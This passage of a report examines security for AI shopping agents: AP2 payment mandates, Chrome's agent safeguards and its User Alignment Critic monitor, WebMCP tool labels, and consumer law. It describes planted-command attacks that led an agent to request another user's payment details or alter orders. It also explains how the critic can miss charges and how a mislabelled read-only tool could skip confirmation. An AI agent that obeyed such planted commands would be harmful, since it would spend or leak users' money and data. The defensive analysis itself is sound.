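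Two further attacks used planted commands. One made the agent request another user's payment details in 90% of tests, and the other altered the order in 56%. Louck and colleagues' own defence blocked both without false alarms, because it can compare the order with the displayed offer and limit whose details the agent may request. The factual sentence creates no mismatch between order and offer, so the defence can only ask the user to confirm spending that the original request did not authorise. If the user has stated a budget, it does not need to ask.

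AP2's designers expect that agents will be manipulated and rely on the signed conditions to limit the damage. Yet Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves those conditions empty. A developer who builds on that sample without adding conditions gets signatures but no automatic spending limit.

There is little evidence of AP2 in everyday use. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, built their own test system because no complete public deployment was available. They catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one setting. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets login standards, announced that it would develop standards for payments by agents, based on AP2 and a similar system from Mastercard.

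### Chrome's limits on its own agent

Google's Chrome browser already includes several measures of this kind. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists of web addresses for each task. Chrome's agent may read pages on the first list, and may read, click and type on pages on the second. A component that sees no web content decides which addresses are relevant. Under the full design, the model would never see a banner from an unrelated advertiser. The first version Chrome released had only the list of addresses where the agent may both read and act.

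The lists can stop a planted command from sending the user's data to an unrelated site, but they cannot help with the shipping box, because the florist's address has to be on the list before the agent can buy anything.

Before each action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal, and can veto it. The critic receives only a summary of the proposed action, not the page's raw content, so a web page cannot manipulate it directly. But it can also miss problems that the summary leaves out. For example, pressing "Place order" fits a request for flowers, and the critic could veto the order over the shipping charge only if the summary included that charge.

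Chrome's agent will also try to pause before a purchase and ask for permission or leave the last step to the user. For the bouquet, this is the most useful of Chrome's protections, since it shows the $39 total to the person paying. The agent also asks before visiting banking or medical sites, signing in with a saved password, or sending a message. People who get many of these requests may start approving them out of habit, much as people in the consent pop-up experiment seldom looked past the first page.

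Parker reports no success rates for these measures. Google tests them with automated attacks and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious weaknesses.

### Tools that websites offer to agents

WebMCP could replace many of the buttons that agents now click. Google (2026) defines it as a proposed web standard that lets a page declare tools for AI agents, such as a checkout tool, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. When an agent calls a tool, the page's own code carries out the action. Websites have been able to sign up for a public trial since Chrome 149. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is not an official web standard.

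A well-made checkout tool could help with the bouquet. If the shipping method is one of its inputs, the agent has to choose one and no longer needs to notice a small tick. But the florist writes the tool, and its code could add premium shipping without listing it as an input. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a tool called "finalizeCart", which might let the agent review the cart or might complete the purchase. The slides leave open whether the site or the agent would be responsible for a misunderstanding, and note that this is not really a security concern. The user could still end up with an unwanted order.

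Google (2026) advises website developers to use separate labels for tools whose output includes outside material such as customer comments, tools that have serious consequences, and tools that only read data. These labels can help an honest shop protect its customers from malicious reviewers. Provenance marking is best suited to this kind of attack by outsiders.

A dishonest shop can mislabel its tool. In separate advice to agent developers, Google (2026) recommends assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only label clearly shows otherwise. An agent that follows this literally might skip a confirmation if the florist has labelled its purchase tool as read-only. The documentation for agent-browser, a program that lets agents control a browser, is stricter. It treats every name, description, label and result from a page as untrusted, and describes the program's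 own marks as cues about where something came from, not as a security boundary.

Google also recommends Spotlighting, filters for planted commands, limits on which sites an agent may contact, and a separate model to compare each call with the user's request. It rates Base64 encoding as suitable for high-risk uses, although the encoding lengthens the text by about a third. Most of this advice concerns hidden instructions. Only the comparison with the user's request and the confirmation before an action have much chance of catching a charge that is honestly described but unwanted.

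### Who decides which parties to trust

Signatures and approved lists give power to whoever issues them. A registry can refuse a tool, a payment network can refuse an agent, and a browser can classify a website as irrelevant to a task. The FIDO Alliance's group on agent authentication has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI and co-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the alliance's payments group. These companies have the expertise and reach to make a standard work, but several also sell goods, advertising or agents and would benefit from rules that suit their products.

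AP2 is an open protocol, and its designers present it as an alternative to separate closed systems run by large retailers and payment firms. A small florist could still be at a disadvantage if verification is expensive or agents prefer familiar names, though no source has documented this so far. There is better evidence for the opposite problem, that identity checks may admit businesses that manipulate agents or customers. Ordinary, identifiable shops ran many of the dark patterns in the website surveys, and the companies that planted recommendations in AI assistants were also real businesses. Most of them could presumably pass an identity check.

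### Whether consumer law covers a deceived agent

The main legal tests for deception refer to people. Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to buy something they would not otherwise have bought. In the United States, the FTC's test is whether a practice is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A fake discount that meets either test is illegal whether a person or an agent reads it.

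The wording of the two tests leaves it unclear whether they cover a design that misleads only agents, such as text that people cannot see or a tool description that no customer reads. A regulator would have to argue that deceiving the agent amounts to deceiving the consumer who sent it. That seems reasonable, since the consumer loses the money.

Rules about particular outcomes are easier to apply. Article 22 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires a shop to get the consumer's express consent to any extra payment. If the shop infers consent from a preset option the consumer has to reject, the consumer can reclaim the money. An EU customer whose agent left the shipping box ticked would therefore seem to have a good claim to the $12, without having to prove that the box deceived anyone.

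The rest of the purchase will usually stand. Under the US federal law on electronic signatures, a contract is not invalid just because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. In a discussion of WebMCP's security, Tom Jones feared that if an agent ordered unwanted goods from Amazon, the cardholder would have to pay, rather than Amazon or the agent's supplier.

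Payment mandates could make such disputes easier to decide, though not always in the user's favour. AP2's signed records can show what the user approved and what the merchant agreed to supply, but the protocol leaves resolving disputes to others. In the bouquet example, the records would prove that the user authorised a $39 order, but they would not include the false claim on the florist's page that only premium shipping arrives before the weekend.
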